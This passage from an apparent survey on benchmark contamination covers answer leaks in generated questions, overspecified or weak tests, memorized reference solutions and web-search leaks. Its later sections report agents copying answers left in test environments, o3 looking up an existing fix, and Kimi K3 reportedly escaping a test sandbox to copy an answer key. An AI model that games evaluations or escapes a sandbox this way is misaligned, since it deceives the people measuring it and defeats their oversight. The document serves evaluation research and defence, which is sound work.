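The evidence that the check improves training is modest. A model trained on 3,000 checked questions solved 19.17% of the 1,899 tasks in CL-bench, compared with 17.75% for one trained on 3,000 unchecked questions. The difference is about 27 tasks, and each result apparently comes from a single training run.

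The AllSpark Team report a larger drop in their paper's introduction. A model answered questions about a well-known technical standard perfectly without the document, but "scored nearly zero once the standard was rewritten". An appendix contains what appears to be the underlying comparison, which is weaker. The original document is RFC 6979, a 2013 internet memo on digital signatures. The question asks for its number, author, date and category, which are all on the title page, and the model scored 100% from memory. The rewritten document is a different standard, about a network protocol, and the question asks for details such as a port number. The model scored 17% without the document.

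So the two scores come from tests that differ in document and question as well as in rewriting. Title-page facts are much easier to remember than a port number deep in a specification, so the model might have scored 17% on the second standard even without the rewriting. The team acknowledge in the appendix that the questions differ. A proper test would ask the same question about the port number before and after changing that number in the document.

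### Documents that nobody has seen

Another way to keep a model from answering from memory is to write a document from scratch. For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid 80 to 90 writers in India to invent 17,954 articles of about 1,000 words on imaginary people, places and events. Other workers, who saw only a summary of each article, wrote five questions about it. As a result, about 20% of the questions have no answer in the text, and the correct response to these is that the article does not contain the answer.

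Without the articles, the models did poorly on RepLiQA. On TriviaQA, whose questions are about real facts, removing the supporting text made little difference, and the GPT models did slightly better without it. With the texts supplied, all 18 models scored lower on RepLiQA than on TriviaQA, and Command R+ scored about half as high. Monteiro and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were relying on memory for TriviaQA. That is likely, given the results without the text, but the two sets have different texts and questions, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how much memory contributed. The models are also from 2024 or earlier.

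As with the invented case files in RECON, a model can still guess some answers. One RepLiQA question asks which incident on October 15, 2023, drew attention to insiders in cybersecurity breaches at educational institutions. The answer is the ransomware attack on Greenfield University, and someone who hasn't read the article might well guess "a ransomware attack". That guess would earn partial credit, because the main score in this study is the share of the words in the correct answer that also appear in the model's answer. A guess is less likely to earn credit when the answer is an unusual constant that the test cases check exactly.

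An invented text may also be easier to work with than a real one, because real regulations have accumulated exceptions, cross-references and amendments over many years that are hard to invent. The AllSpark Team found that documents written entirely by language models were logically simple and much alike, and that training on them brought little improvement, so it altered real documents instead.

### CL-bench and its public documents

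The invented material in CL-bench includes the legal system of a fictional country, and the altered material includes historical events and technical specifications. The rest is real but too specialized or too recent to have appeared much in training data. Dou and colleagues call the benchmark contamination-free. As a check, they gave GPT-5.1 a random sample of 1,000 tasks without the accompanying texts, and it solved 0.9%.

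The AllSpark Team later tried to trace the sources of the 500 texts. By its unofficial estimate, 277 (55.4%) are public documents, 36 are modified public documents, 184 are fictional and 3 are unclear. The public documents have fewer tasks each, so they account for only 44.0% of the tasks. At first sight, a benchmark made mostly from public documents seems bound to be contaminated.

Both findings can be true. The real material in CL-bench includes public documents by design, and a document can be on the web without a model having learned much from it. The grading matters even more, because an answer counts only if it meets every requirement in the task's rubric, which has about 17 on average. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, found that GPT-5.1, when given the text, met 76% of the individual requirements but solved only 22.55%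 of the tasks. Without the text, it could have remembered quite a few of the facts and still solved almost none of the tasks.

Zhong and colleagues classed more than half of the requirements as local rules about the form or handling of an answer, not as facts. In their example, a model has to find problems in a stream of events and record any missing event with the exact label `Sequence_Gap_Warning`. A model that notices the missing event still fails if it uses other words. They estimate that a model could not infer 76.7% of these local rules from the question, which is about seven requirements in an average task. Missing any one of them is enough to fail.

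The 0.9% is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.1, at least, can't solve the tasks without their texts, but weak evidence that the facts in those texts were new to the model. A benchmark whose grader checks only a few constants would not get the same protection from its format. It would be useful to know what share of the individual requirements GPT-5.1 met without the texts, and whether that share was higher for the public documents.

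The scores with the texts supplied show no sign that memory made the public documents easier. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the AllSpark Team's starting model, solved 9.0% of the tasks on public documents and 17.5% of those on fictional or unclear ones. If memory helped a lot, we would expect a higher score on the public documents. But the tasks are different, and the public documents may be harder, as the team suggests. That would also fit the worry that invented texts are simpler than real ones, even when experts write them.

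### How long a new document stays new

Recent documents, such as those in YourBench, take less work to produce than invented ones and are as complicated as any real text. But they often repeat old facts, such as a deadline that has been in force for twenty years. *AntiLeak-Bench* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by automatically building questions from facts that changed after a model's training data ended. A benchmark about rules would do the same by asking about constants that an amendment has just changed. The old value would then be a natural wrong answer, and the benchmark could count how often models give it.

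Unseen documents lose their value once developers train on them. Monteiro and colleagues planned for this by releasing RepLiQA in five parts, one at a time, from June 2024 to June 2025. They considered the first part exposed before its release because they had already sent it to commercial models in their experiments. On that schedule, all five parts have been public for about 18 months, and a model trained in 2026 may have seen all of the invented articles.

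Altered documents can last longer because the designers can alter them again. SeedRG can use new names for each release, and when Liu, Zhang and colleagues rewrote the WikiHop questions four times, the comparison between search tools gave similar results each time. With the returns policy, the designers could publish the version with 23 days and keep one with 26 for later. A model trained on the published version could then remember both the original limit and 23 days, and both would be wrong in the later test.

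## Inspections of questions, tests and reference solutions

Closed-book checks and constant swaps show how a model behaves on an item, but a bad result seldom identifies the part of the item at fault. To find it, a reviewer has to compare the question text, test cases and reference solution with the source document. The question may contain a constant that the model was supposed to find in the document, which raises scores, or the tests may depend on something that neither the question nor the document states, which lowers them. A benchmark with many errors of both kinds can therefore still have a plausible average.

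### How often questions contain their answers

Models that write questions often include answers in them, even when their instructions forbid it. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) used GPT-5 to write questions for testing search tools. Each question had to combine one to four facts from a collection of texts. GPT-5 Nano then judged 48,000 candidate questions on five criteria. One of these, answer exclusion, fails a question that contains any part of the answer or any intermediate step towards it. For example, "The founder of Microsoft, Bill Gates, was born in which year?" fails because it names the founder, whom the reader was supposed to identify. The table shows the share of questions that passed this criterion.

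| Source texts | One fact | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 74.4% | 81.1% | 79.0% | 68.4% |
| Patents | 63.0% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 51.8% |
| US statutes | 69.8% | 75.0% | 71.6% | 63.4% |
| Wikipedia | 80.9% | 72.0% | 63.6% | 56.9% |

In three of the four rows, the rate rises at two facts before it falls, although Cho and Lee describe a steady decline. Questions that need four facts are the worst in every row, probably because they contain more intermediate steps that the wording can reveal. A task that combines constants from three sections of a policy has the same weakness. For instance, a question about the total time limit for club members might mention the basic 17 days in passing.

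The true leak rates are probably lower than these figures. Human reviewers checked 240 of the judge's verdicts on questions and agreed with 108 of the 120 passes but only 61 of the 120 failures. Their check covered all five criteria together, so it doesn't give an error rate for answer exclusion alone.

*Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh, 2026) describes FEEDQ, a system that writes questions to help a model extract details such as drug side effects from medical texts. The writing model sees the correct answers from the start. For up to five rounds, it uses its questions to extract the details, then revises the questions according to which answers it found or missed. The revision instructions prohibited including answers in the questions, but in 42% to 55% of rounds, depending on the dataset, at least one question contained an answer word for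 word. Sharif, Vosoughi and Singh counted only these word-for-word cases. Each round can produce several questions, so the share of individual questions containing such an answer must be lower.

In a separate step, the writing model also checks the questions for leaks and rewrites any that have one. Sharif and colleagues then read 600 of the checked question sets and found a remaining leak in five. They call this a false negative rate of 0.83%, but many of the sets presumably had no leak to begin with. If about half had one, the checker missed closer to 1.7% of the leaks, which is still a good result.

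Questions can still hint at the answers after the literal answers are removed. Sharif and colleagues score the extracted details with F1, which combines accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 100. The average F1 was about 46 with questions that the writing model produced without seeing the answers, and about 80 with the revised and leak-checked questions, which it wrote with the answers in view. Much of this improvement is legitimate, because small models trained on FEEDQ's questions also learned to write better ones without seeing any answers. But a writer who knows the answers can also steer the reader towards them, for example by asking a separate question about skin symptoms, which hints that the patient had some.

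A more reliable precaution is to hide the answer from whoever writes the question. *DR PIXEL* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this in part for a set of questions about scientific papers. The model that wrote the questions received only a paper's abstract and some facts extracted from the rest, and a later step located the evidence and the answer in the full paper. With a rulebook, designers could go further and blank out every number before the model writes the question, so that it can't copy the 17 into the text.

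Questions written by people can also contain their answers. The questions in SWE-bench are bug reports that programmers posted on GitHub, which sometimes include the code that fixes the bug. *SWE-Bench+*, a manual audit from 2024, found solutions in the task descriptions and also found tests that accepted wrong fixes. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent's success rate fell from 12.47% to 3.97% once the auditors excluded successes that depended on either problem.

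### The forms a leaked constant takes

A program that searches the question for the number 17 finds only the most obvious leaks. The table lists some it could miss, using the returns policy with its 17-day limit and 13% handling charge as the example.

| Form of the leak | Example | Why a search for the constants can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Number in words | "seventeen days" | It has no digits |
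| Derived value | "The customer gets back 87% of the price" | 87 is not one of the constants |
| Telling field name | `returned_by_day17` | The number is part of a longer word |
| Copied label | An example input with the category "opened, hygiene-sealed" | The label is not a number |
| Notes from the writing model | "13% is an unusual charge, so a model is unlikely to guess it" | The notes are not part of the question |

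The field name is a bigger problem than it first appears, because if the input already records whether the customer returned the parcel by day 17, the program can just read that field. The model then needs to know neither the limit nor the rule.

The labels that SkillGenBench requires in test inputs do little harm while the test cases stay hidden. If the question includes a sample input, however, its label reveals to the tested model that the policy has a special category for sealed hygiene products. That is fair if the model still has to look up what happens to those products, but not if the task is to work out which category an item belongs to.

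Sharif and colleagues include a similar rule in the instructions for their leak checker. A question may name a general category, such as abnormal blood results, but not a specific value or dose. By the same rule, a question about the returns policy may mention a handling charge but not the amount.

The notes in the last row are easy to overlook. Zhou and colleagues have the writing model explain why nobody could guess the answer, and this explanation is quite likely to contain the constants. If a designer stores these notes in the same record as the question, and the evaluation software passes the whole record to the tested model, the model receives the answer with the task. An auditor should therefore read the exact text sent to the model, not just the question in the designer's files.

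### Tests that require more than the model was told

A designer may hide the test cases, but not the requirements they test. Under the returns policy, a hidden case may test a return on day 18, because the model could have read the rule that covers it. A hidden case that expects returns to be refused on Sundays tests a withheld requirement, because the policy never mentions such a rule.

The score alone doesn't show which kind of case a program failed. In *Relic*'s main experiment, teams of agents using the full system passed 25.9% of the exposed cases and 17.3% of the held-out cases. The paper describes the two sets as testing "visible and withheld requirements". If the task specifications covered the held-out cases, the gap suggests that the agents fitted their programs too closely to the exposed ones, but if they didn't, part of the gap comes from agents failing to guess requirements they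 weren't given.

*Terminal-Bench-LILT* (Kim, Uhlig and colleagues, 2026) requires that an agent be able to infer every tested behaviour from the instruction, the input data or common knowledge in the country concerned, which gives a practical rule for deciding what to withhold. Its 300 programming tasks in ten languages depend on local conventions. One task asks for a program that breaks Czech text into lines. Czech typography has a fixed set of rules about which words must stay together, so the instruction gives a few of them and the tests cover the rest. The German rules on which products qualify for a lower sales tax have too many exceptions for this, so the task on them fixes a date and supplies a list of products, and the tests stay within that list. In a benchmark built from documents, the tests can cover any rule in the supplied document and, beyond that, only ordinary conventions.

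Many well-known tasks fail this standard. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks already screened by people for faults, and the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro. The tests in both come from the change that originally fixed each bug, so they can require incidental details of that change. In one task, programmers must stop a date-entry form from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The hidden test requires the form to output exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. A fix that returns the date as entered, as the form already does with other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

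To find overspecified tasks, Aggarwal and Hu gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each task's description and tests, but not the software project or the original fix. Each model judged whether every correct fix that a competent developer might reasonably write would pass the tests, and scored the task from 1 to 4. A score of 3 means that the tests accept only one of several valid results, and 4 means that they depend on how the programmer wrote the fix. A task counted as overspecified only if both models scored it 3 or higher.

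By this measure, 23% of the Verified tasks (117) and 35% of the public Pro tasks (258) are overspecified. Aggarwal and Hu first tried the method on 206 tasks whose status was fairly clear from human audits and agents' results. It caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. The two models agreed well on these tasks (kappa 0.82) but less well on the full benchmarks (0.61 and 0.62), which contain more borderline cases.

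The error rates make it possible to correct the estimates roughly. If the method catches a share $r$ of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then

$$\text{true share}\approx\frac{\text{flagged share}-f}{r-f}$$

On the clear cases, the method caught 97% of the overspecified tasks from the original SWE-bench but only 78% of those from Pro. With $f$ at 4% for both, the corrected shares are about 21% for Verified and 42% for Pro. The Pro figure is especially uncertain because Aggarwal and Hu had no Pro tasks known to be sound, so they could not measure how often the method wrongly flags such tasks.

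They also checked the flags by having Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tasks' tests so that they no longer required the unstated details. Of 2,186 fixes that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour, 61% passed after this change. This figure overstates the problem, because some wrong fixes also pass looser tests. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed fixes passed. Claude Opus 5.5 was also one of the two judges, so the experiment isn't fully independent of the original verdicts.

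An agent can also pass an overspecified test from memory. On average, the 30 best sets of fixes submitted for Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks. Aggarwal and Hu point out that an agent that passes such a test must have guessed the missing detail, worked it out from the existing code or recalled it from training. A document task with a hidden requirement usually has no existing code, so a pass is more likely to be luck or recall.

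Benchmarks built from documents can have the same fault, because their expected outputs also come from a single solution. If that solution happens to round refunds up, every test case with an odd price requires rounding up, whether or not the tested model was told to do so.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Yao and colleagues studied the opposite fault, tests that check too little. They describe a sound item with a chain of sets:

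$$\mathcal{B}(T)\subseteq\mathcal{B}(P)\subseteq\mathcal{B}(G)$$

Here $\mathcal{B}(T)$ is the behaviour that the tests check, $\mathcal{B}(P)$ is the behaviour that the task requires, and $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the behaviour of the reference solution. The tests should check only required behaviour, and the reference solution should do everything required. An overspecified test violates the first condition, and a misread constant in the reference solution violates the second. Weak tests violate neither, but they cover only a small part of what the task requires.

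The TestJack system looks for faults in programs that have already passed the existing tests. An agent lists the requirements in the task description, studies the program and writes a new test for each requirement that the program seems to violate. A new test counts against the program only if the program fails it, the reference solution passes it, and another agent confirms that the task description requires the behaviour being tested.

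TestJack rejected 1,545 of 4,487 passing programs (34.4%) across five programming benchmarks. The rate was 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, though the last figure rests on only 28 programs. In one case, the official test checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another. The program passed by cutting off the end of the file, which left it unreadable.

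Yao and colleagues did not count cases against a program when the task description was unclear. One description requires output to a file but does not make clear whether the path may contain a colon. Such judgments are hard to make consistently. A reduced version of TestJack reuses each new test on all the other programs for the same task, and the full version confirmed only 49% of the reduced version's rejections. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to unclear task descriptions.

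Before a method like TestJack could audit document tasks, somebody would have to check the constants in the reference solution against the document. TestJack uses the reference solution to confirm each new test, which is reasonable when an experienced programmer wrote the solution and other people reviewed it. But if a language model wrote the solution and misread 17 days as 71, the solution would fail a correct test at 18 days, and TestJack would discard the test.

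### Values that the document does not settle

A question may leave out a value only if the document states it unambiguously. The instruction "Apply the time limit in the policy" is unfair if Section 2 allows 17 days but an FAQ at the end allows 14. It is also unfair if the policy allows returns "within 17 days of delivery" without making clear whether the day of delivery counts as the first day.

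The designer can leave disputed cases out of the tests instead of clarifying the question or choosing another constant. If it is unclear whether the last day for returns is day 16 or day 17, both readings pass tests at 16 and 18 days, while a guess of 14 or 30 fails. The tests are slightly less precise, but that is better than penalizing a model for a defensible interpretation.

The problem is worse when the document contains no value. Suppose Section 5 allows the shop to deduct "a reasonable charge" from refunds on opened goods. The program needs a number to run, so the writing model invents 13% and adds a comment that cites Section 5. The expected outputs agree with the solution because the solution produced them, so the error is noticeable only to someone who checks Section 5.

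An invented constant also easily passes the automatic checks for leaks, because the question doesn't contain it, the value is unusual, and no model recalls it from training. Models fail the closed-book check, as they should, but they also fail the open-book check. A pipeline that discards only easy tasks, as the pass-rate limits in SkillGenBench do, will keep the item as a hard one and count each failure as a misreading of the document. The open-book result is the best warning sign. If several strong models fail with the document supplied, and their programs agree with one another but not with the reference solution, the reference solution is the first thing to check.

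It is uncertain how often writing models invent constants. Cho and Lee provide some indirect evidence. Another of their five criteria is whether the selected evidence is enough to answer the question, and between 1% and 8% of the questions failed it, depending on the source texts and the number of facts. Their questions ask for facts and don't come with programs, so the rate could easily be higher when a model has to supply every number that a working program needs.

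### Auditing one item

The following invented case contains several of these faults. A town has these rules for hiring its hall:

> Rule 3. Anyone who cancels fewer than 11 days before the event pays a fee of 35% of the hire charge.
>
> Rule 6. Registered charities pay a reduced cancellation fee.

A model has written this question:

> Write a function `solve(input_data)` that calculates the fee for cancelling a hall booking under the town's rules. The input has three fields: `days_before_event`, `hire_cents` and `charity` (true or false). Return `fee_cents`. For example, a late cancellation of a $200 booking costs $70.

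It has also written a reference solution and four test cases:

```python
def solve(input_data):
    if input_data["days_before_event"] >= 11:    # Rule 3: notice period
        return {"fee_cents": 0}
    rate = 35                                    # Rule 3: cancellation fee
    if input_data["charity"]:
        rate = 20                                # Rule 6: reduced fee
    fee = input_data["hire_cents"] * rate // 100
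    return {"fee_cents": (fee + 99) // 100 * 100}
```

| `days_before_event` | `hire_cents` | `charity` | Expected `fee_cents` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20000 | false | 0 |
| 5 | 20000 | false | 7000 |
| 5 | 19950 | false | 7000 |
| 5 | 20000 | true | 4000 |

The auditor first checks whether each constant in the solution comes from a sentence in the rules, because a constant should be left out of the question only if solvers can find it in the document. Rule 3 contains the 11 days and the 35%. Rule 6 mentions a reduced fee but gives no amount, so the writing model invented the 20%. The simplest repair is to remove the `charity` field and the fourth test case.

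Next, the auditor reads everything the tested model will see and looks for the remaining constants in any form. A simple search for 11 or 35 would find nothing in the question, but anyone can calculate the 35% rate from the $70 and $200 in the example. A cancellation a year before the event, which costs nothing, would be a safer example.

The auditor then lists what the tests require and finds the source of each requirement. In the third case, 35% of $199.50 is about $69.83, but the expected fee is $70. The last line of the solution rounds fees up to a whole dollar, which neither the rules nor the question mentions. The auditor adds this rounding to the question because it reveals none of the document's constants.

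To check whether the tests are strict enough, the auditor changes each constant slightly and reruns the tests. For example, changing a 35% rate to 34% or 36% changes the expected fees, but changing an 11-day notice period to 10 or 12 days changes no results. Adding test cases with 10 and 11 days of notice lets the tests detect both changes to the notice period.

Finally, someone who has not seen the reference solution writes a program from the rules and the repaired question alone. If its outputs differ from the expected ones, the auditor goes back to the rules to find out why. With the original item, this step would have exposed the invented 20% and the unstated rounding, since a carefully written program would have failed the third and fourth cases. The step would not have exposed the leak or the missing tests around 11 days.

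The repaired question is:

> Write a function `solve(input_data)` that calculates the fee for cancelling a hall booking under the town's rules. The input has two whole-number fields, `days_before_event` and `hire_cents`. The person cancelling does not represent a charity. Return `fee_cents`, rounded up to a whole dollar. For example, cancelling a $200 booking 365 days before the event returns 0.

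The sentence about charities fills a gap that the first repair created. Without the `charity` field, a reader of Rule 6 could not have known whether the reduced fee applied.

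## Answers that reach the model after release or during a test run

Even a carefully audited item can stop working once its designers publish it. The reference solution to the returns task contains all three constants in a few lines of code, so it is much easier to memorize than a policy of many pages. If a developer later trains a model on that solution, or an agent finds it during a test, the model no longer needs the document, even though the question text still contains none of the constants.

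### Published solutions in training data

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. Researchers usually test a base model by giving it a few solved examples and a new question. This study let the models keep writing after the answer and compared the extra text with the rest of the test set. An item counted as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and a model reproduced its full question and reference answer exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

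| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | OpenBookQA items leaked | GSM8K items leaked | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0% | 0.8% | 77.95 | 76.48 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0% | 5.1% | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0% | 4.4% | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% | 85.17 | 68.55 |

HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that Chen and colleagues published with Codex. After solving one of them, ERNIE wrote out the next four in order, with their reference solutions and a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

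The last two columns are averages over 20 benchmarks. Marking the leaked items wrong moves ERNIE from first place to last. This correction is too harsh, because a model may be able to solve a problem it has also memorized. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely lower than it would get on new problems of the same kind.

The leak rates are probably underestimates, since a model can use a memorized solution without reciting it. For a document task, it only has to remember the numbers 17, 13 and 8, not the program's wording.

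The same study repeated an experiment by Schaeffer and Räuker on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Schaeffer and Räuker had found that Kimi K3.1 treated rules that existed only in the hidden tests as part of its instructions in 23.3% of its attempts, while its predecessor, Kimi K3, never did. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale and gives no vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it included all four ranges from the hidden tests. In the repeat experiment, an automatic judge found hidden rules in K3.1 Pro's normal work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for K3.

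Some of these rules could be good guesses, since singers' usual ranges are in music textbooks and a stronger model may be better at predicting what a test will check. But guessing doesn't explain well why K3.1 kept applying one of the rules after Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task file to contradict it. A constant swap tests for the same behaviour.

### Reworded copies

Developers often try to remove test items from their training data by searching for shared strings of words. These searches miss "soft" contamination, where the data contains an equivalent of a test item in different words. The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data, so researchers could search it for such equivalents. They found at least one for every problem they checked in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and for 76% of a set of programming contest problems. They searched only 1% of the data from the main stage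 of training, so the full data probably contains more.

They also trained Olmo 3 on 10,000 examples, of which 5% were reworded items from MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Compared with training on clean data, this raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points on the items they had reworded and 11 points on other MuSR items. Accuracy on a similar benchmark hardly changed.

A closed-book check would probably detect it if a reworded copy of the returns task had taught a model the shop's 17-day limit. The check would miss the gain from copies of tasks about other shops, which can't teach that limit but can raise a model's open-book score without making it any better at reading policies.

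Another sign of exposure is a drop in scores on material published after a model's training data ended. Zhang, Dev and colleagues found in *Test of Time* that this drop depends heavily on how the questions were made. Scores on questions written by a language model could change over time very differently from scores on fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the same material. The lack of a drop on a generated benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the models had not seen the sources.

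### Comparing repeated answers

Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, tried to distinguish recall from reasoning by having a model solve the same problem in several separate sessions. The assumption is that a memorized solution will be the same every time, while one that the model works out will vary. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted nine problems from SWE-bench Verified five times each, and each problem got a score:

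$$0.5\,\bar g+0.3\,(1-d)+0.2\,(1-\sigma)$$

Here $\bar g$ is the average similarity between the model's five solutions and the reference, $d$ is how much the five differ from one another, and $\sigma$ is how much their similarity to the reference varies. A high score suggests that the model is relying on recall.

Three problems scored 0.64 or more and the other six scored 0.53 or less. Song calls this a perfect separation between recall and reasoning and reports a p-value of 0.012, the probability of such a clean split if the scores were unrelated to the groups. But nine problems are weak evidence, because there are only 84 ways to choose three of them, and 1/84, or 0.012, is the lowest p-value this test can give for groups of these sizes. Song also assigned problems to the two groups largely by the behaviour that the score measures, which makes a clean split unsurprising.

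Before the experiment, Song suspected memorization in three of the nine problems, based on earlier reports. Only two of the three scored high, and with these original labels the p-value is 4/84, or 0.048. Song's finding that 33% of earlier contamination labels were false is based on one label out of three, the one for the third problem. That label came from a report about a different model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the report may have been right about that model.

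The method is also a poor fit for document tasks, because a model that reads the policy correctly will use 17 days in all five sessions, just as it would if it had memorized the number. If the model isn't given the policy, five programs with a 30-day limit may only show that it always guesses the most common value.

### Answers left in the test environment

An agent can also find an answer during the test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, searched the records of its own past tests for such cases. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman's summary of the results, defines solution contamination as a model's access to information that improperly reveals the solution. It distinguishes this from grader gaming, where a model exploits a weakness in the scoring.

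Language models searched the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what each agent did, and people confirmed every successful case that CAISI reported. In Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, an agent has to find a secret string. Some agents found one that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file. In SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 solved 2 of 498 tasks after looking up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

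Hamin and Edelman found that solution contamination produced a successful answer in at least 0.3% of the Cybench records and 0.1% of the SWE-bench Verified records. These rates are low, but the reviewing models may have missed cases, and the agents were from 2025 or earlier. CAISI also found that agents tried to solve tasks in unintended ways much more often than they succeeded in doing so.

More recent agents have gone further to get answers. According to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026), Kimi K3 reached the internet from a security test and copied the benchmark's answer key from GitHub. Angulo and colleagues point out that the July 2026 breakout from an OpenAI evaluation showed that isolation can fail against a capable system.

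In a document benchmark, the most likely mistake is copying the whole item into the agent's folder. The agent needs the source document, but this also gives it the reference solution, the test cases and the writing model's notes. Before each run, a program could search the agent's files for every constant in the solution and flag any match outside the source document for investigation.

### Answers found on the web

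In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) studied three Perplexity agents that search the web while answering. They tested the agents on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE, 2,500 expert questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (advanced science questions). They recorded every source the agents retrieved and counted a question as contaminated if any was a copy of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and datasets.

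This happened on about 3.4% of HLE questions, 1% of SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of GPQA questions. When Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percentage points. That changes the overall HLE score by only about half a point, but they note that small differences can decide the ranking of leading models.

The check recognized only certain addresses on one website. Another run limited searches to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary search, which suggests that later pages had helped, though some of that help may not have come from leaked answers. The date filter was also incomplete, because some pages had no recorded date.

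Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, examined the contents of the pages as well as their addresses. They tested the agent Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and had another model judge whether the retrieved text contained both the question and its answer. On MedMCQA, a set of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, the text contained both for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%), and the agent answered about 95% of those correctly.

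Without the questions where the judge detected a leak, the agent's MedMCQA score falls from 87% to about 85%. It scored 72% when it could not search, so the detected leaks explain only a small part of the benefit of searching. The judge did miss some leaks, catching 83% of them in a hand-labelled sample from another benchmark.

Finding the answer doesn't always change the score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another exam set. It got 99% right with search and 97% without, so the leaks could raise its score very little. They would matter much more for questions about obscure constants that the model can't recall.

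### When a search restores the missing document

Web access can spoil a closed-book check even if nobody has published the question or its solution, because the agent can look up the document that the designers removed. Wang and colleagues tested Valyu, an agent that searches selected sources such as the medical research database PubMed. They found no leaks when it answered 100 MedQA questions. On 100 questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, the agent usually found the material that the questions came from. The main text of their paper puts the leakage rate at 78%, while the appendix puts it at 65 of the 100 questions.

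If an agent can search for the shop's policy in a closed-book run, it may find the 17 days and pass. The designers would then wrongly conclude that it had remembered or guessed the number. Similarly, if a constant swap gives the agent a policy with a 23-day limit but the agent checks the shop's website, its program may use 17 days even if the agent never memorized that number. Designers should therefore turn off web access in both kinds of run, or at least block every copy of the source document, which is harder.

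A model without search tools can still answer questions using information from its training data. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the tasks in BrowseComp, a test of web search, without web access.

### Notes and skills from earlier runs

Some agents save notes for later sessions. Suppose an agent writes "Returns: 17 days" during an open-book run, and the designers then start a closed-book run without clearing the notes. The agent can pass by reading them. Changing the order of the runs doesn't fully solve this, because notes from one task can supply constants for another task about the same policy.

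In SkillGenBench, a skill is supposed to carry information from the document to the agent, so a constant in a skill is not in itself a leak. But a reference skill that a model has revised using feedback from the test cases can also contain details that only the tests revealed. If that skill stays in the agent's workspace or becomes public, the agent can use it as an answer key.

Published transcripts can have the same effect. Han and colleagues warn that shared search logs spread benchmark items beyond their original source, although they released their own complete logs so that others could audit the results. A transcript of a successful run on a document task usually contains both the constants and a correct program.

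The simplest precaution is to start every run with empty notes and a fixed set of skills written before any grading. It is unclear how often saved notes affect published scores, but designers could measure this by running the same tasks with and without them.

### How much the remedies help

Keeping reference solutions private stops developers from training on them and agents from finding them online. It doesn't protect constants in a public document, and it prevents outsiders from finding errors such as an invented fee. Requiring a login is not enough either. HLE required one, but Han and colleagues found copies that other people had uploaded without that restriction. Some uploaders had also removed the canary string, a marker that lets developers recognize test data and exclude it from training. *CAISI's Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests giving out solutions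 only on request, which would still allow some outside review.

An isolated environment suits document tasks particularly well because the agent should need only the question, the document and some programming tools. CAISI has decided to run its coding evaluations fully offline. Its agents had mostly used the internet to install software, which designers of document tasks could install in advance. However, isolation can't stop a model from recalling an answer or finding a solution inside the environment.

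Transcript review can catch some of what isolation misses. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes giving the reviewing models a list of known ways to cheat on each benchmark, with examples. For document tasks, the list could include opening a solution file, searching the web for the document's title and reading old notes. Reviewers can also check when each constant first appears. If 17 appears in the agent's program before the agent has opened the policy, it didn't come from the policy. If it appears afterwards, the agent may have read it or recalled it, and the transcript may not show which.

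Changing the constants for each release is the best protection against old leaks, because published solutions and saved notes then give the wrong values. The new solution still needs protection while the test is running. If designers publish the program that generates the new versions, they have to keep its random seed secret, because anyone with both can produce the same constants.

### Recording what a test controlled

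Readers of a published score need to know which of these precautions the evaluators took. Angulo and colleagues designed a form with four fields for this: results on each subgroup of tasks, the software and number of attempts, the controls for each of their five types of contamination, and whether others can generate new versions of the test. Evaluators mark each type of contamination as controlled, not controlled, unknown or not applicable. They fill in the form for each score instead of once for the whole benchmark, because whether an agent finds an answer depends on the particular run.

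For the returns task, the contamination field might look like this:

| Type | Entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Controlled | The designers never published the item or its solution |
| Derivative | Not controlled | The policy is on the shop's website |
| Temporal | Not applicable | The task does not ask for a forecast |
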